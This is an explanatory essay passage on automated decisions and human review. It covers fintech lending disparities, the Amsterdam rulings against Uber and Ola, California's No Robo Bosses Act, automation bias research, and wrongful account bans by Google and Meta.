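During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program provided small businesses with more than $800 billion in loans through private lenders. A formula based on each firm's payroll set the size of its loan, and the government guaranteed the full amount, so the lender lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. But many lenders received far more applications than they could process, and they decided which firms to serve.

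Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, measured who received these loans. Black-owned firms got 26.5 percent of the loans made by fintech lenders, the online companies with the most automated systems, but only 3.3 percent of those made by small banks. The gap might exist because Black owners applied to fintech lenders more often, so the researchers looked for better comparisons.

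While the program was running, some smaller banks began using outside software to process applications. Black-owned firms had received 4.4 percent of these banks' loans before the change. That share then rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. About 4 points of the increase remained after the researchers controlled for loan size and the firms' location and type.

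The researchers also obtained about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to different lenders roughly at random. Fintech lenders were equally likely to lend to Black-owned firms and to others. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan. They were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone, so the lender they were sent to affected whether they could borrow at all.

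This is partly because automation makes small loans cheaper to process and lets lenders reach places where they have no branches. Prejudice also seems to have contributed. Automation had a larger effect in areas with more racial animus, as measured by racist internet searches, tests of bias and other indicators. The researchers mostly inferred an owner's race from name and location, roughly what a loan officer would have seen. One of them worked for a company that supplied some of the data.

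This automation checked documents such as payroll records. It did not predict who would repay, so we can learn little from the study about whether credit scores are fair. The study is relevant to the hope that people will be merciful if they have the freedom. Bankers had an unusually good opportunity to be kind, because they could have moved a struggling firm to the front of the queue at almost no cost to the bank. Yet the lenders that left more to human discretion treated Black-owned firms worse.

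Other kinds of lending may involve less discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that differences in risk, such as lower credit scores and higher debts, explain most of the gap in mortgage refusals between minority and White applicants. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risks the researchers could not directly observe explain at least some of it. Automated systems that do not consider race were also less likely to approve minority applicants. Replacing loan officers with software would not close a gap that comes from credit records.

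Hiding a sensitive fact from the software does not always make the final decision fairer. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to guess how others had done on a math test. Participants saw some facts about each test-taker, including gender, and the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants guessed on average that women had done worse, although women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the gap in the guesses disappeared. The experiment measured guesses in a laboratory, and the researchers call the results preliminary. But an employer could easily make the same mistake by removing gender from a score and then giving it to a manager who can see each applicant's name.

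### When an override helps

The case for overriding a system is strongest when the person knows a relevant fact that the system did not have, as was probably true of the suppliers who extended credit to obscure businesses. The case is much weaker when the person has the same facts but feels differently about them, or stands to gain from the decision. An institution can ask anyone who overrides a system to write down the missing fact, as the loan officers in Zhejiang did in their comments, and later check which kinds of fact mattered.

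A lender should check refusals especially carefully, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could require a second person to approve any refusal that goes against the model's recommendation, or it could lend to a random few of those applicants anyway. If most of them repaid, the lender would know that its officers were being too harsh.

Whether a lenient override is worthwhile also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with the landlord's minimum score. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, approval is justified whenever the applicant has a better than one-in-four chance of doing well. Profit, tenure and default rates mostly measure the harm to the bank or the employer. Someone who also counted the harm to the applicant might approve of many overrides that would be errors by these studies' measures.

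Mercy is even harder to identify in such data. The merciful loan officer in the earlier example agreed with the score and lent anyway, so the loans lost money, as a careless officer's might have. To tell whether the loans were worth making, researchers would have to find out whether the borrowers later kept their homes, found work or fell further into debt. The Swedish study of credit records, which looked at people's later employment, came closer to doing this than any of the experiments on lending.

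A bank that wanted to allow both equity and mercy could ask its officers which one they were exercising. If an officer claims to know something the score leaves out, the bank can check the claim against repayments. If an officer accepts the score and wants to help anyway, the bank should treat the expected loss as spending and give the officer a budget for it.

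## Dismissal by algorithm and what counts as human review

Asking staff to explain their overrides works only if they look at each case closely enough to notice decisions they should override. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had looked closely enough before the company shut four drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed every case, but for three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act".

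### The Uber and Ola drivers

Three of the four drivers were based in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber sent each driver a message saying it had deactivated their account for fraud. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes how Uber said it decided to close accounts. Software applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud and alerted Uber's risk team when it found some. Under internal protocols, employees on the team had to consider other facts as well as the software's information. Two of them then had to agree before Uber closed an account.

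A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialized team investigated each alert and that both employees had to agree. The appeal court overturned that finding, the barrister Turner (2023) notes. The procedure Uber described had not changed, but the judges wanted evidence that the staff had followed it.

Uber could provide little evidence of human review. Its team worked in Kraków, Poland, and had not contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to a temporarily blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. An account from the drivers' side in the AI Incident Database adds that Uber had not made the team members' qualifications clear.

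Requiring two reviewers to agree is a stronger safeguard the more independent they are. If each separately confirms a false accusation half the time, both will confirm it only a quarter of the time. If both read the same software report without calling anyone, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before he lost his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. He therefore lost the part of his case that depended on the decision being solely automated, and the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused him information about the decision. Oddly, Article 22 of the GDPR offers no protection once a person has taken a real part in the decision, even if they decide badly.

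Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. The court ruled that this did not justify telling the drivers nothing, and ordered Uber to give them the data behind the decisions so they could check it. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

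Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, won a related case on the same day. WageIndicator reports that they had asked about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola kept on them, and about how it allocated rides. Across the cases, the court treated several everyday operations as automated decisions, including calculating fraud scores, rating drivers and assigning rides.

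A person can review a proposed dismissal, but not every ride offer in the few seconds before it expires. The foundation WIE International argues, in a collective claim published on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak, that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation both break Article 22. If the foundation is right, Uber will need a legal exception or a different system, because adding reviewers would be impractical.

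### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, the authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers whom its software suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 drivers in France. The authority says Uber has since changed its practices.

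Uber has appealed. In Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The count of 126 drivers covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The objection is still understandable, since the fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126. But the authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, because a penalty based on a few drivers' lost earnings would hardly affect a company of its size. The fine does not compensate anyone, and a Swiss group that helped the French drivers is preparing a separate lawsuit to seek compensation.

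Even a brief suspension can matter to someone with no other income. A driver who clears €100 a day loses €500 if suspended for a five-day working week, and a successful review afterwards comes too late to pay that week's rent.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has tried to specify what a reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

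The reviewer may use the same data as the system. The act also lists other evidence, such as a manager's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but does not require any of it. The bill was stricter in June, when it would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

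The committee's example shows why the change matters. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to judge how safely people drove. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost their bonuses as a result. Suppose a company dismissed a driver because such a camera had recorded five dangerous incidents. A reviewer could open the log, count five incidents and confirm the score. A more careful reviewer would watch the video and see other cars cutting the driver off. Both would be using data the system had collected, so the act would seem to allow either method, although only the second tests whether the system was right.

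Customer ratings create a similar difficulty. The act mentions online customer reviews as possible corroboration, but if a system has marked a waiter down because of poor reviews, a manager who reads the same reviews learns nothing new. She might learn something by asking his colleagues or checking whether the complaints were about the kitchen.

The employee receives a written notice at the same time as the decision. The notice must include a statement that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and the name of someone to contact for more information. On request, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's data. The June version would have given the employee a copy of the previous 12 months' data, along with the system's output and the name of its supplier.

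A description may not be enough to find a mistake. Someone who learns that the system used "driving incidents" knows roughly what the accusation is, but needs the date and time of each incident to check where they were. The act also gives employees no right to be heard before the decision or to appeal afterwards. An employer could comply without ever speaking to the person it dismissed, which was a large part of what the Amsterdam judges held against Uber.

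### Who is left out, and who enforces the law

California's act probably wouldn't help the drivers in the Amsterdam case. The June version covered independent contractors and "deactivation" from an app. The final text protects "employees", and California law generally treats ride-hailing drivers as independent contractors. The National Law Review describes this as a carve-out for gig workers, although no clause mentions them by name. Uber and Lyft were among the companies that registered their opposition in June. The word "deactivation" still appears once in the enforcement section, apparently left over from the earlier version.

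Enforcing the act is mainly up to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Employees can also sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under another law, but the National Law Review says the act does not let them recover lost wages or damages for distress. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

Whether a $500 penalty deters employers from skipping reviews depends on the chance of being caught. If a proper review costs $100 in staff time, an employer that skips 1,000 reviews saves $100,000. If the state caught all of them and counted each as one violation, the penalty would be $500,000. Skipping reviews therefore saves money, on average, if the state catches fewer than one in five. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry a large employer more than the penalty.

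One provision helps employees considerably. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. California employers will have a similar reason to keep records.

The act is a scaled-back version of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. In his veto message, which the committee quotes, he accepted that such systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even innocuous tools. He also opposed limiting the use of customer ratings, which he thought could help employers reward good work. The new bill dropped that limit and employers' duty to tell workers and job applicants about a system before using it.

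Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the June version, arguing that any misstep would lead to costly lawsuits and that the bill would discourage tools that might reduce bias. The concern about cost is reasonable for a small company that uses software to count late arrivals. It is less persuasive for dismissals, which are rare enough at most companies that someone could spend an hour on each.

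### The European and Colorado approaches

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers the people California left out. It applies to companies that organize work through an app or website, and its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

| | California's SB 947 | EU Platform Work Directive |
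|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of most employers | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed |
| What a person must do | Corroborate a decision based primarily on a system | Make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account |
| What the worker is told | That a system was the main basis, with a description of their data on request | The reasons, in writing, by the day the decision takes effect |
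| Review afterwards | No right to one | On request, with a reply within two weeks |

The directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. That protection is useful because a reviewer who reinstates a driver later caught cheating will have to explain why, while one who followed the software probably won't be questioned.

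The two-week deadline is still a long time to go without pay, and companies outside the platform economy are not covered. A warehouse worker in Rotterdam whose employer uses software to decide on dismissals would have to rely on Article 22 or on national employment law.

Article 22 and the California act depend on how far the decision-maker relied on a system, which is hard to prove because a manager can always say that the score was one factor among many. Colorado instead presumes that a score influenced the decision if the employer has seen it, under a November 2026 rule for SB 26-189, its law on automated decisions.

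This presumption could be unfair to a manager who ignored the score. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and with a presumption the case does not depend on a manager's memory of their own reasoning. If employers can rebut it, the best evidence would be a provisional decision that the manager wrote down before looking at the score.

### Why reviewers agree with the computer

Automation bias is excessive trust in a computer, and it may have misled some of Michigan's fraud investigators. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system did not raise an alert, or may follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews decades of research on this bias and finds that experts are susceptible too. For example, police officers in London who checked matches from a live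 facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were.

Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Explaining how a system reached its result is another obvious remedy, but it can make people trust the system more, including when the system is wrong.

People also make the opposite mistake, overruling systems that were right. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. The hiring managers who overruled a job test and hired people who left sooner made a similar error. A reviewer can therefore defer too much in some cases and too little in others, and an employer cannot fix both by telling staff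 to be more sceptical.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson of the University of Washington and her colleagues tested how people respond to biased advice. They asked 528 people to choose among job applicants for 16 occupations. The résumés were comparable in quality, and names and memberships suggested each applicant's race. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favored applicants of one race.

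Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant, which supports Colorado's presumption. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13 percent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes, but it did not remove the recommendations' influence.

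The participants were making hypothetical choices, and a recruiter who had to work with the new employee might take more care. The applicants were also about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject any particular recommendation. But much real discrimination also happens between similar applicants. If a system prefers the White applicant in 90 of 100 close contests, each recommendation looks defensible, and only someone who counts all 100 will notice the bias. An employer therefore can't rely on people who review one case at a time to catch it.

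### When oversight protects the system

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can catch a system's mistakes.

His second, more serious criticism is that requiring oversight that does not work makes matters worse, because it persuades the public that a flawed system is safe to use. An agency can praise a system's accuracy when it wants to buy the system, then point to the human reviewer when somebody complains. Austria's employment service, for example, called its algorithm for assessing job seekers objective and precise, then told critics it was merely a "second opinion".

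Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who do it. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system. The employees in Kraków could be in much the same position if Uber blamed them for a wrongful deactivation.

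Green also questions whether frequent overrides are a good sign. European guidance suggests that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer almost always agrees with the system. He replies that if a system needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that agencies justify each system in writing, with evidence that any proposed oversight works, and win public approval before adopting the system.

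His argument seems right about reviewers who see the same facts as the system and have to guess whether it made a mistake. They have to beat a system that was adopted because it outperformed people. But much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An accusation of fraud concerns something that has already happened, and the driver may be able to explain it. A reviewer who learns that a road was closed does not need to be better than the software at spotting suspicious detours.

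Green's own review provides some support for this, citing a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a screening tool's errors. His alternative would also be hard to apply to private employers. Voters can approve or reject a welfare agency's algorithm, but they have no vote on Uber's fraud software. Regulators or unions would have to take the public's place, and until they do, individual review may be the only protection a driver has.

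### What a real review needs

Suppose one employee has to review 200 proposed deactivations in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The employee has time to open a file, read the software's reason and click a button, but not to call the driver.

If a proper review takes 20 minutes, one person can complete 24 in an eight-hour day, so 200 cases a day require nine people. A single reviewer could instead skim 181 of the files for 30 seconds each and have time to review the other 19 properly. But skimming may miss the doubtful cases, because a false accusation can look just as convincing as a true one until somebody asks about it. The company could also reduce the number of cases by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags someone.

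Extra time is of little use without independent evidence that could show the system is wrong. In Michigan, many investigators confirmed false findings of unemployment fraud because they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. The invented figures below show how much difference better evidence could make. The software has accused 200 drivers of fraud; 150 committed it and 50 did not.

| How the employee reviews the cases | Innocent drivers cleared | Guilty drivers cleared | Innocent drivers who lose their accounts |
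|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the software's report | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Also examines the trip records | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| Also hears the driver's explanation | 40 | 15 | 10 |

Hearing the drivers saves 35 more innocent people than reading the report, but it also clears ten more guilty ones. A driver with a family to support would probably accept that trade-off, though a company that counts only its losses from fraud might not. The company could monitor the drivers it clears, so a mistaken clearance need not be permanent.

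The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result without harming their own career. If a company pays reviewers by the number of cases they close, or asks for a written justification only when they disagree with the software, agreeing will be easier. Requiring a short reason either way would remove the extra work of disagreeing. A company could also ask reviewers to record a provisional view before they see the software's conclusion, which Green considers promising.

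Finally, the company needs records of overrides and the reasons for them, because the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose the software makes 1,000 accusations, 20 of them false, and two reviewers each check them all and override 20, a rate of 2 percent. One reviewer corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes. The other picks cases at random and corrects, on average, 0.4.

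To tell them apart, somebody has to reinvestigate a sample of their decisions, including cases where they agreed with the system. The company can also mix in old cases whose answers it already knows and count how many false accusations each reviewer catches. These checks would have given the Amsterdam court much better evidence than a description of Uber's protocols. They would also show which of the software's rules produced the most false accusations, so the company could change them instead of correcting the same mistakes every day.

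### An accurate dismissal can still be harsh

Suppose a courier marks 12 parcels as delivered before delivering them. The software detects that she was miles from the addresses. A reviewer checks the location data, calls three customers and speaks to the courier, who admits it. Her son had been taken to hospital, and she was afraid of missing her delivery target. She delivered all 12 parcels the next morning.

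The accusation is true, and the reviewer has corroborated it with good evidence. Under California's act, the employer can now dismiss her. On a generous reading, the act leaves some room for equity, because the reviewer might call the output "incomplete" for leaving out the emergency. But the act requires the reviewer to judge only whether the output is sound, not whether dismissal is a proportionate response.

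If she had marked the parcels early just to go home, no missing fact would excuse her. A manager might still show mercy and give her another chance because she is young, or sorry, or has nowhere else to work. The act does not forbid mercy, but a reviewer whose only task is to corroborate fraud reports has no reason to consider it and probably no authority to grant it.

A rule that everyone gets a warning for a first offense with no lasting loss would spare some couriers without relying on anyone's discretion. For more serious offenses, somebody has to choose the penalty. The Platform Work Directive makes a person responsible for ending an account, which gives that person a chance to make this choice but does not require leniency.

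Recording each reprieve and the reason for it would make favoritism easier to detect. It would also help to ask the reviewer separately whether the accusation is true and whether the worker should lose the job because of it. California's act requires an answer only to the first question.

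## A father's Google account: wrongful flags and reputation

A company may refuse to correct a mistake even when its staff have the authority to do so. In February 2021, Google closed the account of a father in San Francisco because its software had flagged photos of his young son as child sexual abuse material. He had taken them for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google twice refused to restore the account.

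*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) identifies the father only by his first name, Mark. His son had a painful swelling in the groin, and a nurse asked for photos before a video appointment the next morning. Mark took them on his Android phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. The doctor used the photos to diagnose the problem, and antibiotics quickly cleared it up. Two days after taking the photos, Mark got a notice that Google had disabled his account because of "harmful content".

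### Who decided at each step

Software made the first decision in the case, but people were involved in most of the later ones:

| Who decided | What they had to go on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google's software | The photos | Flagged them as possible abuse |
| Google's human reviewer | The photos | Agreed, so Google closed the account and reported Mark |
| National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports | Google's report | Alerted the authorities and counted the boy as a potential victim |
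| Google, on appeal | Mark's explanation of the infection | Refused to restore the account and gave no reason |
| San Francisco police | Everything in the account | Found that no crime had occurred |
| Google, on a second appeal | The police report | Refused again |

Mark had once worked as an engineer on a tool for taking down videos, and he assumed that Google would clear up the mistake as soon as a person looked at his case. But the reviewer saw the same photos as the software, and nobody could tell from the photos alone that Mark had taken them for an innocent reason.

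Google had some grounds for its decision. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted pediatricians so that its reviewers would understand medical photos, and that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in Mark's. The reporter saw the photos and found the decision to flag them understandable. Google's staff also found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember it and could no longer watch it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

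Still, the lack of a visible rash was weak evidence against Mark's explanation, which he could have supported with the clinic's messages. In a nearly identical case, Cassio, another father whose account Google had closed, showed a Houston detective his messages with a pediatrician, and the detective quickly cleared him. Google did not restore Cassio's account either.

According to EFF, a digital rights group, Google employees looked through Mark's entire collection of photos of family and friends. This led to a second accusation, about a video he could not see, even though a closer look is often an innocent person's best protection. The police had access to everything Google had and found nothing criminal.

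### What Mark lost

Mark lost more than ten years of emails, photos and contacts, including pictures from his son's first years. His phone plan was with Google, so he also lost his number. Without his number and email address, he could not receive the security codes he needed to sign in to other accounts, and the police investigator could not reach him. Mark learned about the investigation from a letter ten months after it began. He spoke to a lawyer about suing Google but decided it probably wasn't worth $7,000.

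The accusation could also damage a person's standing with people who knew nothing about it. Cassio lost his email account while he was buying a house. His mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to change his email address, and his real estate agent had to vouch for him.

Pope Leo lists a person's reputation among the things institutions should not leave entirely to software. Katell (2020), in *Reflections on Algorithmic Reputation*, argues that a just society needs reputation systems that are transparent, accountable and respectful of people. Google's procedure did poorly on transparency and accountability, because Mark did not know about the video when he appealed and Google did not explain its refusal.

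A mistaken judgement can also spread to other companies. Staff at the national center add newly discovered abuse images to a database that technology companies use for scanning. If they had added Mark's photos, another company could have flagged anyone who had a copy. His wife deleted the photos from her iPhone because she was afraid of this.

### Why accurate detectors accuse innocent people

Abuse images are rare among the photos people store, so even an accurate detector can flag many more innocent images than images of abuse. Suppose that 1 image in 100,000 shows abuse, and that a detector catches 99 percent of those images and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Among 10 million images, 100 show abuse. The detector catches 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 innocent images, so about 99 percent of the images it flags are innocent.

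The table shows what happens to the same 10 million images under different assumptions:

| Images that show abuse | Innocent images wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

The first and last rows describe the same detector. Its flags are much more reliable in the last row because abuse images are more common there, as they might be in the files of people the police already suspect.

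Human reviewers help, but may not help enough. Suppose in the first row they clear 95 percent of the innocent images and confirm 95 percent of the guilty ones. They would confirm about 94 correct flags and 500 false ones, so about five in six confirmed accusations would be false. Photos like Mark's are especially likely to be among those 500, because they look explicit and only the context makes them innocent.

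These figures are invented, and Google's system may be far more accurate. PhotoDNA, a scanning tool that Microsoft released in 2009, turns known abuse images into digital codes and searches for matches, so it should rarely flag a new family photo. But the software that flagged Mark's photos, which Google developed in 2018, looks for abuse in images that nobody has reported before.

In 2021, Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material. If it was right about 99.9 percent of them, it wrongly disabled about 270. The New York Times found two such cases. Jon Callas, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought there could be thousands more, because most people would not want to publicize an accusation like this.

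### Why companies still scan

Companies scan images because doing so can protect children. A new image may lead the police to a child whom someone is still abusing. In 2021, the national center alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims. That number wrongly includes Mark's and Cassio's sons, but many of the others may have been in danger. Finding and removing old images also helps, because it keeps more people from looking at a child's abuse.

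American law requires companies to report the abuse material they find, and officials criticize those that seem to do too little. New Mexico's attorney general has accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of failing to deal properly with child exploitation. Meta says in *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) that it reports more to law enforcement than anyone else in the industry.

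Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, says wrongful flags are inevitable when companies scan billions of images. She thinks most people would probably accept them to identify abused children, but she says companies need a "robust process" for clearing innocent people and restoring their accounts.

This seems right, and it suggests treating a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Reviewing 10,000 false flags takes up reviewers' time and intrudes somewhat on users' privacy, but wrongly closing 10,000 accounts would do far more harm. A company could stop an account from sharing images while it investigates and leave the person's email and telephone working.

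Google has little financial reason to take this trouble. If it wrongly closes an account, it loses one customer, but restoring a real abuser's account could endanger a child and disgrace the company. Carissa Byrne Hessick, another law professor, suspects that Google finds it easier to turn such customers away than to decide which photos of children are appropriate.

But false reports can also harm children, because police who investigate a family like Mark's have less time to look for abused children. An abuse investigator testified in New Mexico's case against Meta that the company's AI was inundating investigators with false claims, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*.

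### Account bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 users contacted the BBC to complain about bans, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One of them, a former teacher in London whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and decided he had broken the rules. Instagram restored the account and apologized in late July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

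Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. That July, it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and images relating to children. Schneider (2025) explains in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta also widened its rules so that a person could lose an account for liking or saving prohibited content.

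The complaints continued in 2026. A teacher in Chicago said Meta had rejected his appeal within minutes, according to CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI. In October, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Meta was still banning people and organizations without clear reasons. Critics accuse the company of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts.

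More than 65,000 people have signed a petition about disabled accounts, according to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook*. The petition shows that many people are angry but not how often Meta is wrong, because people who broke the rules can sign too. The cases in which Meta reversed itself are better evidence of its mistakes. Meta told one Maryland family "We got this wrong", but only after a television station intervened. Several other users got their accounts back after journalists contacted the company. People without a journalist's help may have had equally good cases.

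The Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds, reviewed its first account ban in June 2026. More than 750 people submitted comments, many saying that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board said an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. It asked companies to let people explain themselves in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. But the Board has no authority to hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

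### The European right to complain

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge these decisions. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to let people complain free of charge for at least six months after their content is removed or their account is closed. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

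The rule about human involvement applies only to complaints, so software can still close the account. The supervision requirement is also fairly loose, since one employee could supervise thousands of decisions while examining few of them. The DSA would not have helped Mark, who lives in the United States. It might not help a European in his position either, because Article 20 covers platforms that spread content to the public, and private photo storage probably doesn't count.

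Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users contested. The error rate for all decisions could be much lower, because people are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong.

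Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one such body's work from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Type of decision | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes in which it saw the content | 2,907 | Disagreed with the platform in 59% |
| Account suspensions in which it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | Disagreed with the platform in 35% |
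| Default decisions, in which the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | Decided for the user without a review |

The 59 percent figure includes disputes about harmful posts that platforms had left up, so it does not mean that platforms wrongly punished users in most cases. The figure for suspensions is more relevant, but it comes from less than 3 percent of over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. If platforms mostly supplied content when they expected to win, the real error rate could be higher. The default decisions show only that the platform did not provide the evidence.

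A default decision may not restore an account, because the DSA does not let these bodies impose binding decisions on platforms. Appeals Centre Europe also does not accept disputes over child sexual abuse material, so people whom Meta has falsely accused of offenses involving it cannot appeal there, although they can still go to court.

American users have less protection. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their contract by canceling the site's account. The court held that Section 230, a law that protects online companies from many lawsuits, covered Meta's decision.

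### Clearing the innocent and readmitting the guilty

Mark needed Google to withdraw a false accusation and restore his account. That would not have been an act of mercy, because offering to forgive him would have implied that he was guilty. Cassio's case is slightly different because a support representative told him that sending the photos to his wife had violated the chat service's terms. If those terms did prohibit medical photos, making an exception would have been equity. Google could write that exception into its rules and accept a message from a doctor as evidence.

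Mercy becomes possible when someone has broken a rule. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta had permanently banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Among other offenses, he had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but objected that Meta had no intermediate penalty for such serious threats. It suggested a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating circumstances, to give the user a chance of rehabilitation.

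Meta already offers some leniency automatically. It gives users strikes for many violations, and each strike expires after a year, much as a credit bureau must eventually delete an old debt. Article 23 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) also leaves room for a second chance. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, but only after a warning and for "a reasonable period of time". They must consider how serious the offenses were and, if possible, what the person intended. Platforms can still close accounts permanently under their own rules.

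A second chance may put other people at risk. If Meta had readmitted the man who threatened the journalist and he had not changed, she would have been in danger. She told the Board that he had also stalked her offline. The same concern makes it easy to defend a permanent ban for someone who really has shared images of child abuse.

Even then, a company could return the person's lawful files without letting them use its services again. Someone guilty of a serious offense may still need tax records, contacts and photos of relatives. Google did not return Mark's files, even though he was innocent. The San Francisco police had kept the contents of his account on a thumb drive, and he was trying to get a copy from them.

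## Judges and language models given the same case

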